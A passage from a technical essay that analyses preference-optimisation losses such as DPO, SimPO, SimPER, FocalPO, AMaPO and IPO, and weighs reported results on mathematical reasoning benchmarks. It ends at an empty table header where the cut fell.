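Fan and colleagues attribute this contrast to the data, but they also set β to 2 for the similar pairs and 10 for the others. At β = 2 and γ = 6, the average log-probability per token must be 3 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one before the weight falls to 0.5, so a typical token in the chosen response must be about 20 times as probable. Few pairs of readable answers would meet that target. Almost every weight would stay near 1, and training would resemble the unweighted objective that produced gibberish in Rafailov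 and colleagues' samples. At β = 10, the same γ requires a ratio of only 1.8. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the data from that of β.

### What division by length does

SimPO has to divide by length because it has no reference model. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token solution has a log-probability of about −10.5 and a 1,000-token solution about −105. Comparing the totals would heavily favour the shorter solution, whereas dividing by length gives −0.105 for each. DPO removes the length-related difference in totals at the start of training by subtracting the reference log-probability.

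Dividing by length also changes the update. The gradient of a total log-probability is the sum of the per-token gradients, and averaging multiplies each of them by 1/|y|, which is 0.01 for a 100-token solution and 0.001 for a 1,000-token one.

How much this changes the whole update depends on how closely the token gradients align. If they are equally large and all point the same way, the longer solution's gradient is ten times as large as the shorter one's without normalisation and the same size with it. If they instead point in unrelated directions, the longer solution's gradient is about 3.2 times as large (√10) without normalisation and 0.32 times as large with it. Real solutions probably fall between these two cases.

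A solution's length also affects how quickly DPO's weight fades. Suppose training makes every token of a rejected solution 1 per cent less probable and leaves the chosen solution unchanged. The rejected solution's log-probability falls by about 1 if it has 100 tokens, and by about 10 if it has 1,000. At β = 0.1, the DPO weight drops from 0.5 to 0.475 for the shorter solution but to 0.27 for the longer one. SimPO's margin would change by 0.02 in both cases at β = 2.

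In mathematics, normalisation prevents a few very long solutions from dominating a batch. It also weakens the push against the sound steps in a long incorrect solution, but it weakens the push against the mistake equally. If the error is in one 20-token line, each of those tokens is pushed down a tenth as hard in a 1,000-token solution as in a 100-token one with the same weight. A model can therefore incur a smaller penalty per token by making the same mistake in a longer solution.

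### Different weights within a pair

In every paired loss so far, one number multiplies both sides of the pair, apart from any division by length. SimPER gives each side its own weight. It uses the length-normalised probability

p(y) = π(y | x)^(1/|y|)

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Its reciprocal is the perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Xiao and colleagues' loss is simply

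L = −p(y⁺) + p(y⁻)

It needs no reference model, β or target margin. By their count, DPO has one such setting to tune, SimPO two and KTO three.

Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, reach the same formula from reinforcement learning. They give each correct solution a reward R of +1 and each incorrect solution −1, and then maximise the average of

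R × p(y)

This objective is called Off-RL. Ordinary policy-gradient training maximises expected reward using samples from the policy, so each response already counts in proportion to its probability. Offline samples come from a fixed dataset, so Off-RL includes the probability explicitly. The raw probability would be too small to be useful for long solutions. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the raw probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 100 tokens and about 10⁻⁴⁶ for 1,000 tokens. The length-normalised probability is 0.9 for both.

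The gradient follows from writing p(y) as exp((1/|y|) log π(y | x)) and applying the chain rule:

∇[R × p(y)] = R × (1/|y|) × p(y) × ∇log π(y | x)

The reward sets the sign, and the factor p(y)/|y| is the weight. If the data consist of pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution, adding the two terms gives

(p(y⁺)/|y⁺|) ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − (p(y⁻)/|y⁻|) ∇log π(y⁻ | x)

Oh and colleagues obtain the same expression by differentiating the negative of the SimPER loss, which proves that the two methods have the same gradient. With rewards of +1 and −1, the Off-RL objective for a pair is p(y⁺) − p(y⁻), which is the negative of the SimPER loss, so minimising the loss maximises the objective. Off-RL is slightly more general because it can use unpaired solutions, such as six correct and two incorrect ones.

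Xiao and colleagues argue that these weights stop the rejected response from dominating the update. They reason that the gradient of log π(y⁻ | x) contains the factor 1/π(y⁻ | x), so the gradient grows very large as the rejected response becomes improbable. Oh and colleagues make a similar argument.

This overstates the danger, because the gradient of the probability itself shrinks as the probability falls. A language model computes token probabilities from scores called logits. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This derivative is larger for less probable tokens, rising from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.9 at p = 0.1, but it never exceeds 1. If every token in a response has probability p, SimPER's extra factor turns 1 − p into p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at both 0.9 and 0.1. SimPER's gradient is therefore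 largest in the middle of the range, like KTO's.

The balance between the two sides depends on which response the model prefers. Suppose two solutions have the same length, and their normalised probabilities are 0.9 for the correct one and 0.6 for the incorrect one. The correct solution then has 1.5 times the weight of the incorrect one. If the model prefers the incorrect solution instead, with the probabilities reversed, the downward push has 1.5 times the weight of the upward push.

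The weight also fades slowly. In the earlier example of two 300-token solutions, training lowered the rejected solution's typical token probability from 0.9 to 0.775. This reduces its SimPER weight by only 14 per cent, whereas the DPO weight fell from 0.5 to 0.018. The log-ratio would have to reach about −690 for the SimPER weight to fall to a tenth of its starting value. In a long Off-RL run, Oh and colleagues counted how often an incorrect solution's normalised probability fell below 0.2, and the count rose sharply only after the model's accuracy had begun to collapse.

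Reports of SimPER's performance conflict. Xiao and colleagues found that it beat the best existing methods by up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while Fan and colleagues call its performance unsatisfactory. Each team was promoting its own method. According to Oh and colleagues, LG AI Research has adopted SimPER for training at industrial scale.

### Should misranked pairs count for more?

Researchers also disagree about how to weight pairs that the model ranks wrongly. FocalPO and AMaPO change the weights on these pairs in opposite directions, and both papers report better results than DPO.

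Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reduce the weight on misranked pairs. They cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues which found that DPO rarely corrects such pairs even though it gives them the largest weights. Liu and colleagues conclude that this effort is largely wasted, and that the model would learn more from pairs it can already rank. With p = σ(m), they multiply the DPO loss by p^0.05, which changes the weight to

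σ(−m) × p^0.05 × (1 + 0.05 log p)

To test the idea, they also trained a model with the opposite emphasis, multiplying the DPO loss by 1 − p. That model did worse than DPO, and FocalPO did better. The weights show that this was an uneven contest:

| Margin | DPO | FocalPO | Opposite emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

FocalPO changes DPO's weights by at most a fifth over this range. The opposite version raises the weight on misranked pairs by only 13 per cent at a margin of −2, but cuts the weight on correctly ranked pairs by about three-quarters at a margin of 2. This cut may explain its poor result.

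Liu and colleagues describe FocalPO's weight as highest for margins near zero, but under their formula it peaks at about −2.2. They used β = 0.01 for one of their two models, Mistral 7B, so a pair would need a log-ratio gap of about −220 to reach that peak. For margins above the peak, FocalPO still gives worse-ranked pairs more weight, though the weight rises less steeply than in DPO.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, take the opposite view. They argue that existing losses spend too much of their gradient on pairs the model already ranks correctly and too little on its mistakes. Their method starts from SimPO and replaces the fixed target margin with one that depends on how a pair compares with the rest of its batch. If s is the pair's SimPO score difference, and the batch has mean μ and standard deviation d, they compute

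g = max(μ(μ − s)/d, 0)

The target margin is βe^g if g is positive and 0 otherwise.

If β = 3 and the batch has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2, a misranked pair with s = −0.6 has g = 0.6 and a target of about 5.5. Its weight is therefore 0.998, compared with 0.65 without a target. A pair with s = 1.8 has no target and a weight of 0.14.

The extra margin goes to pairs below the batch average, even if the model already ranks them correctly. In this example, the model ranks both a pair just below the average and a pair just above it correctly, but the first has a weight of 0.92 and the second 0.35. If the average were negative, the formula as printed would instead give the extra margin to the better-ranked pairs.

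AMaPO's results are good but do not clearly support the reasoning behind it. Starting from the Llama 3 8B base model, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.4 per cent, against 22.0 for SimPO and 18.2 for DPO. Removing the adaptive parts of the margin reduced AMaPO's score to 20.7. But with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, removing them raised the score from 46.1 to 47.2. Removing the rule that gives above-average pairs no target raised it further, to 48.6, though scores on MT-Bench, another test of chat quality, fell in both cases.

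The two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, although both used Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 and prompts from UltraFeedback. Different reward models labelled the two teams' pairs, and the two methods modify different losses. DPO scored 48.2 per cent in Liu and colleagues' tests and 40.3 in Deng and colleagues', so AMaPO's 46.1 is lower than Liu and colleagues' DPO baseline. Relative to each team's own SimPO result, FocalPO gained 1.0 point and AMaPO 1.4. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points.

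The Mistral 7B base model results come closer to a fair comparison, because both teams report 21.5 per cent for SimPO. AMaPO scored 24.3 and FocalPO 22.5, which favours amplifying misranked pairs. But the teams' DPO scores differ by more than five points, and Deng and colleagues cite FocalPO without testing it.

Deng and colleagues define a misranked pair differently from FocalPO. They count a pair as misranked when the policy gives the rejected response the higher average log-probability, which can be true before training begins. FocalPO's weight depends on DPO's margin, which is 0 for every pair at the start and turns negative only if training makes the chosen response less likely relative to the rejected one. Both methods could therefore help without contradicting each other.

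Neither team trained on mathematical solutions. A verifiable reward makes it less likely that a badly misranked pair has the wrong label, which removes one reason to reduce its weight. It does not address Liu and colleagues' argument that the model may be unable to learn from such a pair even when the label is right.

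## How well do offline methods do on mathematics?

The claim that offline preference training is weak at mathematics can mean several things. The strongest version is that training makes a model less accurate. A milder version is that training helps, but no more than SFT on the correct solutions alone, so the incorrect solutions add nothing. The claim may also mean that offline training does worse than online training, but that comparison changes the data as well as the loss, so it needs separate evidence. When offline training is compared with the starting model and with SFT, the results vary by model, and two teams that tested the same model disagree.

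### An early result on Llama 2

Pang and colleagues published an early comparison in 2024, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They ran DPO on the pairs from their first round of sampling, starting once from the chat model and once from a model already trained with SFT on the chosen solutions. They also trained with DPO plus an NLL term, a loss that pushes up the probability of the chosen solution. On GSM8K they scored one solution per problem, generated by greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice test of science questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

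| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the provided solutions | 63.5 | – | – |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO from the chat model | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO from the SFT model | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with an NLL term, one round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

DPO improved the chat model's GSM8K score by 6.2 points but finished 3.4 points behind SFT on the chosen solutions. This is the fairer of the two SFT baselines because it uses the same correct solutions as DPO. The test has 1,319 problems, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to about 1.9 points. The 3.4-point gap is therefore suggestive, while the 1.7-point gap to SFT on the provided solutions could easily be chance.

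The evidence against DPO is stronger on MATH, where SFT raised accuracy by 4.3 points and DPO, using the same correct solutions, didn't raise it at all. Pang and colleagues write that DPO degraded the model, but the fall from 12.5% to 12.4% is only about five problems out of 5,000.

DPO did the clearest damage when it started from the SFT model, lowering the score by 4.9 points on GSM8K (65.2 to 60.3) and 6.3 on MATH (16.8 to 10.5). The drop on MATH is about nine standard errors, so the choice of test problems can't explain it. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended SFT on the chosen responses before DPO when the data come from another model. Here that step lowered DPO's final score on both mathematics tests. In their survey of mathematical reasoning, Wang and colleagues list sensitivity to the quality of the earlier SFT among DPO's weaknesses, though they give no scores for it.

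DPO beat SFT on the ARC-Challenge science questions from either starting point, so it didn't struggle with step-by-step reasoning in general. One difference is that ARC-Challenge has no worked solutions, so the model wrote every chosen response, whereas humans wrote some of the chosen responses for GSM8K. But the tasks differ in many other ways. For example, ARC-Challenge questions have four options, so a model can guess correctly a quarter of the time.

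The last row of the table shows that training on the incorrect solutions helped. With the same pairs, DPO plus the NLL term reached 73.1 per cent on GSM8K, 7.9 points above SFT on the chosen solutions. SFT on twice as many solutions reached only 66.9. Pang and colleagues suggest that SFT did worse because it taught the model to write solutions of that general kind without teaching it to distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones. When they trained on correct solutions alone, the log-probabilities of the incorrect ones also rose, and stayed close to those of the correct ones.

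These scores come from an older generation of models. Qwen3-4B-Base, with about a seventeenth as many parameters, gets 75.5 per cent on GSM8K before any preference training.

### Three newer models

Oh and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, in the August 2026 version of their paper. They took about 12,000 problems from MATH, sampled eight solutions to each from the model they would train, and discarded problems where all eight were correct or all were wrong. They trained for at most three passes, stopping early if accuracy on held-out problems got worse.

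The table gives the average over seven tests: GSM8K, MATH500, Math-Perturb (altered versions of MATH problems), an English translation of the 2023 Chinese college entrance examination, OlympiadBench, two years of the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and three years of AIME. RPO is Oh and colleagues' name for DPO with an NLL term. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen solution is less probable under the model being trained than under the reference model.

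| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.75 | 43.56 | 29.63 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 40.79 | 45.73 | 28.96 |
| DPO | 47.85 | 45.58 | 29.66 |
| RPO | 45.30 | 45.65 | 29.49 |
| DPO-Positive | 44.94 | 47.15 | 25.04 |
| KTO | 46.23 | 46.36 | 29.32 |
| Off-RL | 46.26 | 47.38 | 29.67 |

DPO improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 9.1 points and finished 7.1 points ahead of SFT, so neither complaint about DPO holds for that model. It improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 2.0 points, the same as SFT. DPO did not improve the third model, though it finished 0.7 points ahead of SFT.

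On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DPO and SFT tied overall, but DPO was ahead on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME, while SFT was ahead on the other four tests. On Math-Perturb, DPO scored 38.1, below both SFT (40.1) and the untrained model (39.8), even though it had gained more than four points on MATH500. Some of what DPO taught this model may apply only to problems like those in its training set. On Qwen3-4B-Base, however, DPO raised the Math-Perturb score from 33.2 to 43.7.

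Five of the six methods left Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct within 0.7 points of its starting score. The model had already been instruction-tuned, and Oh and colleagues note that such models are known to gain less from further training on mathematics. The sixth method, DPO-Positive, lowered the score by 4.6 points, with MATH500 falling from 43.2 to 33.3. This is the only large fall below a starting model in the table, although DPO-Positive is designed to protect correct solutions. Oh and colleagues tuned its penalty on Qwen3-4B-Base, so the setting may not suit Llama.

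Learning the answer format may well account for some of DPO's large gain on Qwen3-4B-Base. A base model has had no training in following instructions, and the prompt asks for the answer in a particular form, stated exactly once. A model that solves a problem but ignores the format gets no credit. But format is a poor explanation of the gap between DPO and SFT, because SFT also trains only on solutions whose answers the checker could read, and it gained only two points.

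The difference in scoring may explain more. Oh and colleagues averaged over eight sampled solutions per problem (32 for AMC and AIME) at a temperature of 0.7, at which the model sometimes picks less probable tokens. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60 samples out of 100 and training raises this to 90. The sampled score for that problem rises by 30 points, but greedy decoding might have given the right answer both times. Training that concentrates probability on solutions the model already favours would therefore look better under Oh and colleagues' scoring than under Pang and colleagues' greedy decoding. Scoring the same models both ways would show how much of the gain comes from this concentration.

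The two papers also report opposite effects from the NLL term. Adding it to DPO raised Llama 2's GSM8K score by 11.3 points but lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average by 2.6 points. On GSM8K alone, RPO did beat DPO for Qwen3-4B-Base, by 88.6 to 85.1, but only when the NLL term had a weight of 1. At weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 2, RPO scored between 81.4 and 82.1. A real improvement would be unlikely to appear at one weight and vanish at half and double that weight, so the 88.6 was probably due to chance.

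### A conflict over Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, tested DPO on the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B model and got a less favourable result. They sampled eight solutions to each problem in a collection of 57,000, paired a correct one with an incorrect one, and trained for two passes. On an average of five tests, DPO scored 41.0 per cent. The starting model had scored 35.0 and an SFT model 44.4, so DPO helped but fell short of SFT. (The abstract of the paper gives 35.0 as the score that their own method, Balanced Preference Optimization or BPO, improved on "over DPO". That is the starting model's score, and BPO's lead over DPO is 5.7 points, not 11.7.)

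The most striking drop is on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 23.3 per cent to 6.7 per cent, but one year of AIME has only 30 problems, so this is a fall from seven solved to two. The trained models' AIME scores are all whole multiples of one-thirtieth, which is consistent with a single attempt at each problem. If DPO lost five problems and gained none, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would go in the same direction about one time in 16.

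AIME counts for a fifth of the average, so one AIME problem changes it by 0.67 points. The last column below leaves AIME out. Cal-DPO is a variant of DPO that also constrains the size of the implicit rewards.

| | AIME problems solved | Average of five tests | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 | 35.0 | 37.9 |
| SFT | 6 | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| DPO | 2 | 41.0 | 49.6 |
| IPO | 3 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
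| SLiC | 3 | 41.7 | 49.7 |
| Cal-DPO | 6 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 7 | 44.9 | 50.3 |
| BPO | 9 | 46.7 | 50.8 |

Four AIME problems account for most of SFT's apparent advantage over DPO. Without AIME, the gap shrinks from 3.3 points to less than one, all the trained models score within two points of each other, and IPO comes first instead of BPO.

The other tests are not very stable either. The AMC scores for these trained models move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a test of 40 problems, so SFT's lead over DPO of 62.5 to 55.0 amounts to three problems. On MinervaMath, a set of quantitative science questions, DPO rose from 13.2 to 39.3, ahead of SFT at 30.5.

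Oh and colleagues' results make it less likely that DPO destroys this model's ability on AIME. They used 90 problems with 32 attempts at each, and DPO raised the score slightly, from 10.8 to 11.6. The two studies used different training data, so this is not an exact replication, but Oh and colleagues' measurement is much more precise.

DPO gained a similar amount on MATH500 in both experiments, 4.8 points in Sun and colleagues' and 4.3 in Oh and colleagues', but SFT reached 73.2 in the first and only 66.8 in the second. Sun and colleagues took their SFT model from earlier work and do not show that it learned from the same problems or solutions as their DPO model, so its higher score could come from better data. Oh and colleagues used solutions sampled from the same model for the same problems in both methods, which makes their experiment the better test of whether training on incorrect solutions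 helps.

Sun and colleagues also ran DPO on three other models. The average scores after training were 18.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 28.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 42.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They give a starting score only for the last model, 43.8. The one-point drop is very weak evidence that DPO made the model worse, because the two averages probably don't cover the same problems. The starting model's AMC score is 50.6 per cent, which no whole number of correct answers out of 40 would give, so it probably took a different version of the test.

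### Learning rates and lucky runs

Any comparison of training methods depends on how well the researchers tuned each one. Oh and colleagues varied DPO's learning rate on Qwen3-4B-Base and kept β at 0.1. The model scored 38.75 before training.

| Learning rate | Average after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.93 | +0.2 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 39.18 | +0.4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 47.85 | +9.1 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.63 | −4.1 |

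A researcher who tried only one of these learning rates, with the same model, data and loss, could have concluded that DPO does nothing, works very well or harms the model. Doubling the best rate turned a gain of nine points into a loss of four. The choice of β mattered less. Average accuracy was 47.3 at β = 0.05, peaked at 47.85 at β = 0.1 and fell to 44.8 at β = 0.3, still six points above the starting accuracy.

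This makes the older results harder to interpret. Pang and colleagues tried several values of β and of the NLL weight, but report only one learning rate, 7 × 10⁻⁷, which lies between the two lowest rates in the table. Both of those rates barely changed Qwen3-4B-Base, but the comparison is not direct, because Pang and colleagues trained a model 17 times as large with smaller batches. Their model was learning something, since the log-ratio gap kept widening. But plain DPO and DPO with an NLL term may have different best learning rates, so a rate that suits the combined loss might have put plain DPO at a disadvantage.

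Sun and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for Oh and colleagues, 5 × 10⁻⁶, but with batches of eight instead of 64, so their model took eight times as many steps for the same amount of data. This may have been too much training for DPO, since performance fell sharply when Oh and colleagues doubled the rate, but nobody has tested this.

Uneven tuning can also exaggerate DPO's advantage. Oh and colleagues searched over settings for each of the preference methods, but trained SFT at one standard learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵. Some of DPO's seven-point lead over SFT on Qwen3-4B-Base could disappear if SFT were tuned as thoroughly. Because they ran the searches on that model, the results in the other two columns are less certain for every method.

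Two runs with the same settings differ because of random choices such as the order of the examples. Oh and colleagues repeated DPO on Qwen3-4B-Base with three random seeds and got average scores of 47.85, 46.22 and 46.98, a standard deviation of 0.82. The main table happens to contain DPO's best run and Off-RL's worst. Over three seeds, DPO averages 47.02 and Off-RL averages 46.72, practically a tie. DPO's gain over the starting model is still more than eight points, about ten times the standard deviation.

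If runs on the other models vary as much, the 0.15-point gap between DPO and SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is too small to show which is better, and so are most of the differences in the Llama column. The true variation may be larger than the variation measured across the three seeds. Oh and colleagues generated their training solutions with one constant seed, so the repeated runs probably shared a dataset. Sampling new solutions for each run would add more variation.

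When KTO's constant λ is the same for correct and incorrect solutions, it scales the entire loss, so AdamW should largely cancel its effect. Yet in the tuning data, halving λ cut the average from 46.2 to 41.4, while doubling it gave 45.2. Gradient clipping, which caps unusually large gradients, could explain part of the drop, because a smaller loss produces smaller gradients, which reach the cap less often. Whatever the cause, a nearly five-point change from a setting that should hardly matter is a good reason not to rank these methods on single runs.

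### Who wrote the solutions

Most of the successful runs trained a model on solutions sampled from it beforehand. Oh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DPO on Math-Step-DPO-10K, a public dataset whose solutions did not come from that model. The average score rose by 5.5 points, from 38.75 to 44.22, compared with a gain of 9.1 points when the model trained on its own solutions. Most of the shortfall was on a few tests. The GSM8K score was 77.9 instead of 85.1, while the AMC score was within two points of the result with the model's own solutions.

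Oh and colleagues suggest that the origin of the solutions may be partly responsible. The experiment can't confirm this, because the public dataset also uses different problems and compares individual steps instead of complete solutions. The experiment does show that DPO can improve a model on mathematics with solutions from elsewhere.

Pang and colleagues sampled their pairs from the original chat model, which may also have contributed to the losses they saw after SFT. SFT changed the model before DPO began, so neither the correct nor the incorrect solutions were quite what it would then have written. Sampling new pairs from the SFT model would have tested this explanation.

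GSM8K scores can fall after training on general-instruction preference data that contains no mathematics, as happened with HyPO. This side effect matters in practice to anyone who wants a chat model to keep its arithmetic, but it does not show that a model fails to learn from correct and incorrect solutions when trained on them.

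## What happens when every label is certain?

One explanation for DPO's uneven results on mathematics is that the labels are certain. People may disagree about which of two summaries is better, but an answer check always ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one. Oh and colleagues argue that DPO may not be robust to such labels. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) had already presented the core of this argument for preference data in general.

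### From a certain label to an infinite gap

Under the Bradley-Terry model, when the reward gap is g, the better response wins with probability σ(g). A response that wins with probability p must therefore have a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). DPO replaces real rewards with implicit ones, so its loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals this value. Dividing by β gives the log-ratio gap.

| Probability that the chosen response wins | Best margin | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 |
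|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

When an answer check labels the pairs, the correct solution always wins, so p is 1 and no finite margin minimises the loss. At DPO's ideal optimum, the rejected solution has zero probability. β, the constant meant to keep the policy near the reference model, doesn't affect this optimum, because an infinite margin divided by any β is still infinite.

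The mathematics is sound, but the argument depends on treating the result of a check as a Bradley-Terry probability. The result can also be treated as a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. With these rewards, the best policy under the original RLHF objective has a log-ratio gap of 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1. A Bradley-Terry labeller with the same rewards would pick the correct solution only 73 per cent of the time. The gap becomes infinite because a preference pair records only which solution won, not the size of the rewards.

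The infinite gap is also not obviously harmful, since nobody wants a model to produce wrong solutions. Oh and colleagues' argument depends on the further premise that correct and incorrect solutions share many tokens, so that relentlessly pushing down the incorrect ones can damage the correct ones. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, add that the optimum guarantees very little about the chosen responses. They analyse a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, trained on pairs that have no responses in common. Such a policy minimises the DPO loss if it gives the rejected responses zero probability and the chosen ones more than zero, even if almost all the probability has gone to responses outside the dataset.

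### How far a finite run gets

No training run reaches an infinite margin. A toy equation shows how quickly the margin grows when its speed equals the sigmoid weight:

dm/dt = σ(−m)

Starting from m = 0, the solution is t = m + e^m − 1. The margin keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because the sigmoid weight on the gradient shrinks without ever reaching zero. The margin takes about 8 units of time to reach 2, 58 to reach 4 and 2,988 to reach 8.

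When training stops therefore matters as much as the margin it is heading towards. A run that stops after 103 units has a margin of 4.6, which is the best margin for labels that are right 99 per cent of the time. Stopping there has the same effect on the margin as assuming a 1 per cent chance that the label is wrong. A lower learning rate also keeps the margin smaller, because training moves less far along the curve in the same number of steps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a remedy, and Oh and colleagues used it in their experiments.

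β matters in a finite run too. Fisch and colleagues write that it can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but "cannot alter the final destination". The slowing can be enormous, however. Suppose plain gradient descent trains on a single pair, with learning rate η, and the bracket in the DPO gradient has a constant length G. Each step then increases the margin by ηβ²G²σ(−m), so one unit of toy time lasts 1/(ηβ²G²) steps. In the number of steps that takes the log-ratio gap to 40 at β = 0.1, a run at β = 0.5 would reach a gap of only about 14.5. To reach 40, it would need more than 300,000 times as many steps.

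DPO looks worse in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own demonstration. They trained a policy to choose among three options, using a dataset in which one option beats both of the others. After 18,000 steps, the DPO policy always chose that option, however strong the regularisation. But they used the Adam optimiser, which, like AdamW, partly offsets the fading of the weights, so the margin could grow much faster than in the toy equation. Language models also train on far more varied pairs, and usually make only a few passes over them.

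In the toy equation, doubling the learning rate adds only about 0.7 to a margin of 2 or more. Yet doubling it turned DPO's large gain on Qwen3-4B-Base into a loss. The slow margin growth that comes from treating labels as certain does not easily explain such a sudden collapse, which suggests another cause, such as steps that are too large or interference between examples.

### Three ways to keep the target finite

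Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as the solution. They trace the problem to the function log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit, and use the preference probability p itself instead. This leads to a squared loss on the log-ratio gap (leaving out a constant factor):

L = (Δ − 1/(2τ))²

τ sets the strength of the regularisation, as β does in DPO, and the target gap is 1/(2τ). If 2τ = β, this is the squared loss from the earlier comparison of weights. Its gradient is the bracketed term in DPO's gradient multiplied by 2(Δ − 1/(2τ)).

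At τ = 0.05 the target gap is 10. The multiplier is −20 at a gap of 0, so a gradient step widens the gap. The multiplier is 0 at the target. At a gap of 40 it is +60, so a step narrows the gap, and the multiplier is three times as large as it was at a gap of 0.

The strength of the regularisation does affect IPO's optimum. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one always wins, IPO's best policy gives the winner a probability of 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. DPO's best policy gives it a probability of 1 in both cases.

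But IPO narrows a gap by pushing the chosen response's probability down and the rejected one's up. In the earlier worked pair, the log-ratios of −5 and −45 are 40 apart, so with a target of 10, IPO would lower the correct solution's probability even further.

IPO also does not fix the overall level of the two probabilities. Log-ratios of −50 and −60 meet a target difference of 10. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best policy, but only if the data cover every response the reference model can produce. Their appendix gives a counterexample with three equally likely responses, only the first two of which are compared in the data. At τ = 0.5, the probabilities 0.73, 0.27 and 0 are optimal, but so are 0.0073, 0.0027 and 0.99. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the IPO policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be unbounded when the data cover only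 some responses. A mathematics dataset with a few solutions to each problem covers almost none of the possible responses.

Label smoothing keeps DPO's loss but replaces the certain label with a slightly uncertain one. If ε is the assumed chance that the label is wrong, the loss is

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

and the weight on the pair becomes σ(−m) − ε. At ε = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.4, reaches 0 at a margin of 2.20 and is −0.08 at a margin of 4. It never falls below −0.1, so the reverse push is much gentler than IPO's, which grows without limit. For a reliable answer check, an error rate of one in ten is a fiction, but it gives the developer a finite target and lets β set the corresponding log-ratio gap again.

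The third method is the reward distillation that Fisch and colleagues propose. They first train a separate reward model on the preference data and use it to score every response once. They then train the policy to reproduce the differences between the scores:

L = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βΔ)²

The scores are finite, so the target is too. But this only moves part of the problem to the reward model, whose score gaps would keep widening if it trained forever on labels that are certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF works despite such labels because its reward models underfit them in practice. Distillation relies on the same underfitting. In mathematics, a developer can skip the reward model and use the verifiable rewards of 1 and 0. The target gap is then 1/β, as in the original objective, and, as Fisch and colleagues point out, the method becomes IPO.

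Fisch and colleagues also criticise IPO's handling of chains of comparisons. If A beats B and B beats C, adding the result that A beats C should strengthen the case for A, but in their analysis it shrinks the difference between A's and C's scores by a third. This objection doesn't apply to pairs made by checking answers, because no solution is correct in one pair and incorrect in another.

### How much certain labels explain

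Labels can also be certain outside mathematics. Pang and colleagues' science questions had known answers too, and DPO beat SFT on them. Even in chat data, where people disagree, most datasets record only one judgement per pair. If 80 per cent of people would prefer one answer, three labellers would all choose it only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), but a single label can't show any disagreement, and it enters the DPO loss exactly as the result of an answer check does.

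Margins may still grow further on mathematical data than on chat data, because labels for correct and incorrect solutions conflict less often. In chat data, one labeller may reward a long answer and another a short one on a similar pair, so the two updates partly cancel. Fisch and colleagues' proof excludes this cancellation because its policy has separate parameters for every response and can fit each label independently.

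The experiments by Fisch and colleagues give little sign that the infinite target holds DPO back on chat data. On a dataset of helpful and unhelpful answers, the basic form of distillation won 48.2 per cent of comparisons with DPO and lost the same share. Distillation did beat DPO on summaries when they built a misleading link between length and preference into the training data, with shorter summaries preferred at least half the time. But it also beat IPO, which has a finite target too, so a finite target cannot fully explain the advantage.

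If certain labels were the main problem in mathematics, losses with a finite target should beat DPO consistently. Several comparisons bear on this. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) took correct reasoning steps from GSM8K and made rejected versions by replacing the digits with random ones, so there was no doubt about which step was better. They trained Falcon2-11B first with SFT and then with several preference losses, each tuned separately. Oh and colleagues tested an offline version of A*-PO, which also uses a squared loss with a finite target but scores each solution separately. The table adds Sun and colleagues' result for IPO and gives accuracy in per cent.

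| Test | DPO | Loss with a finite target |
|---|---|---|
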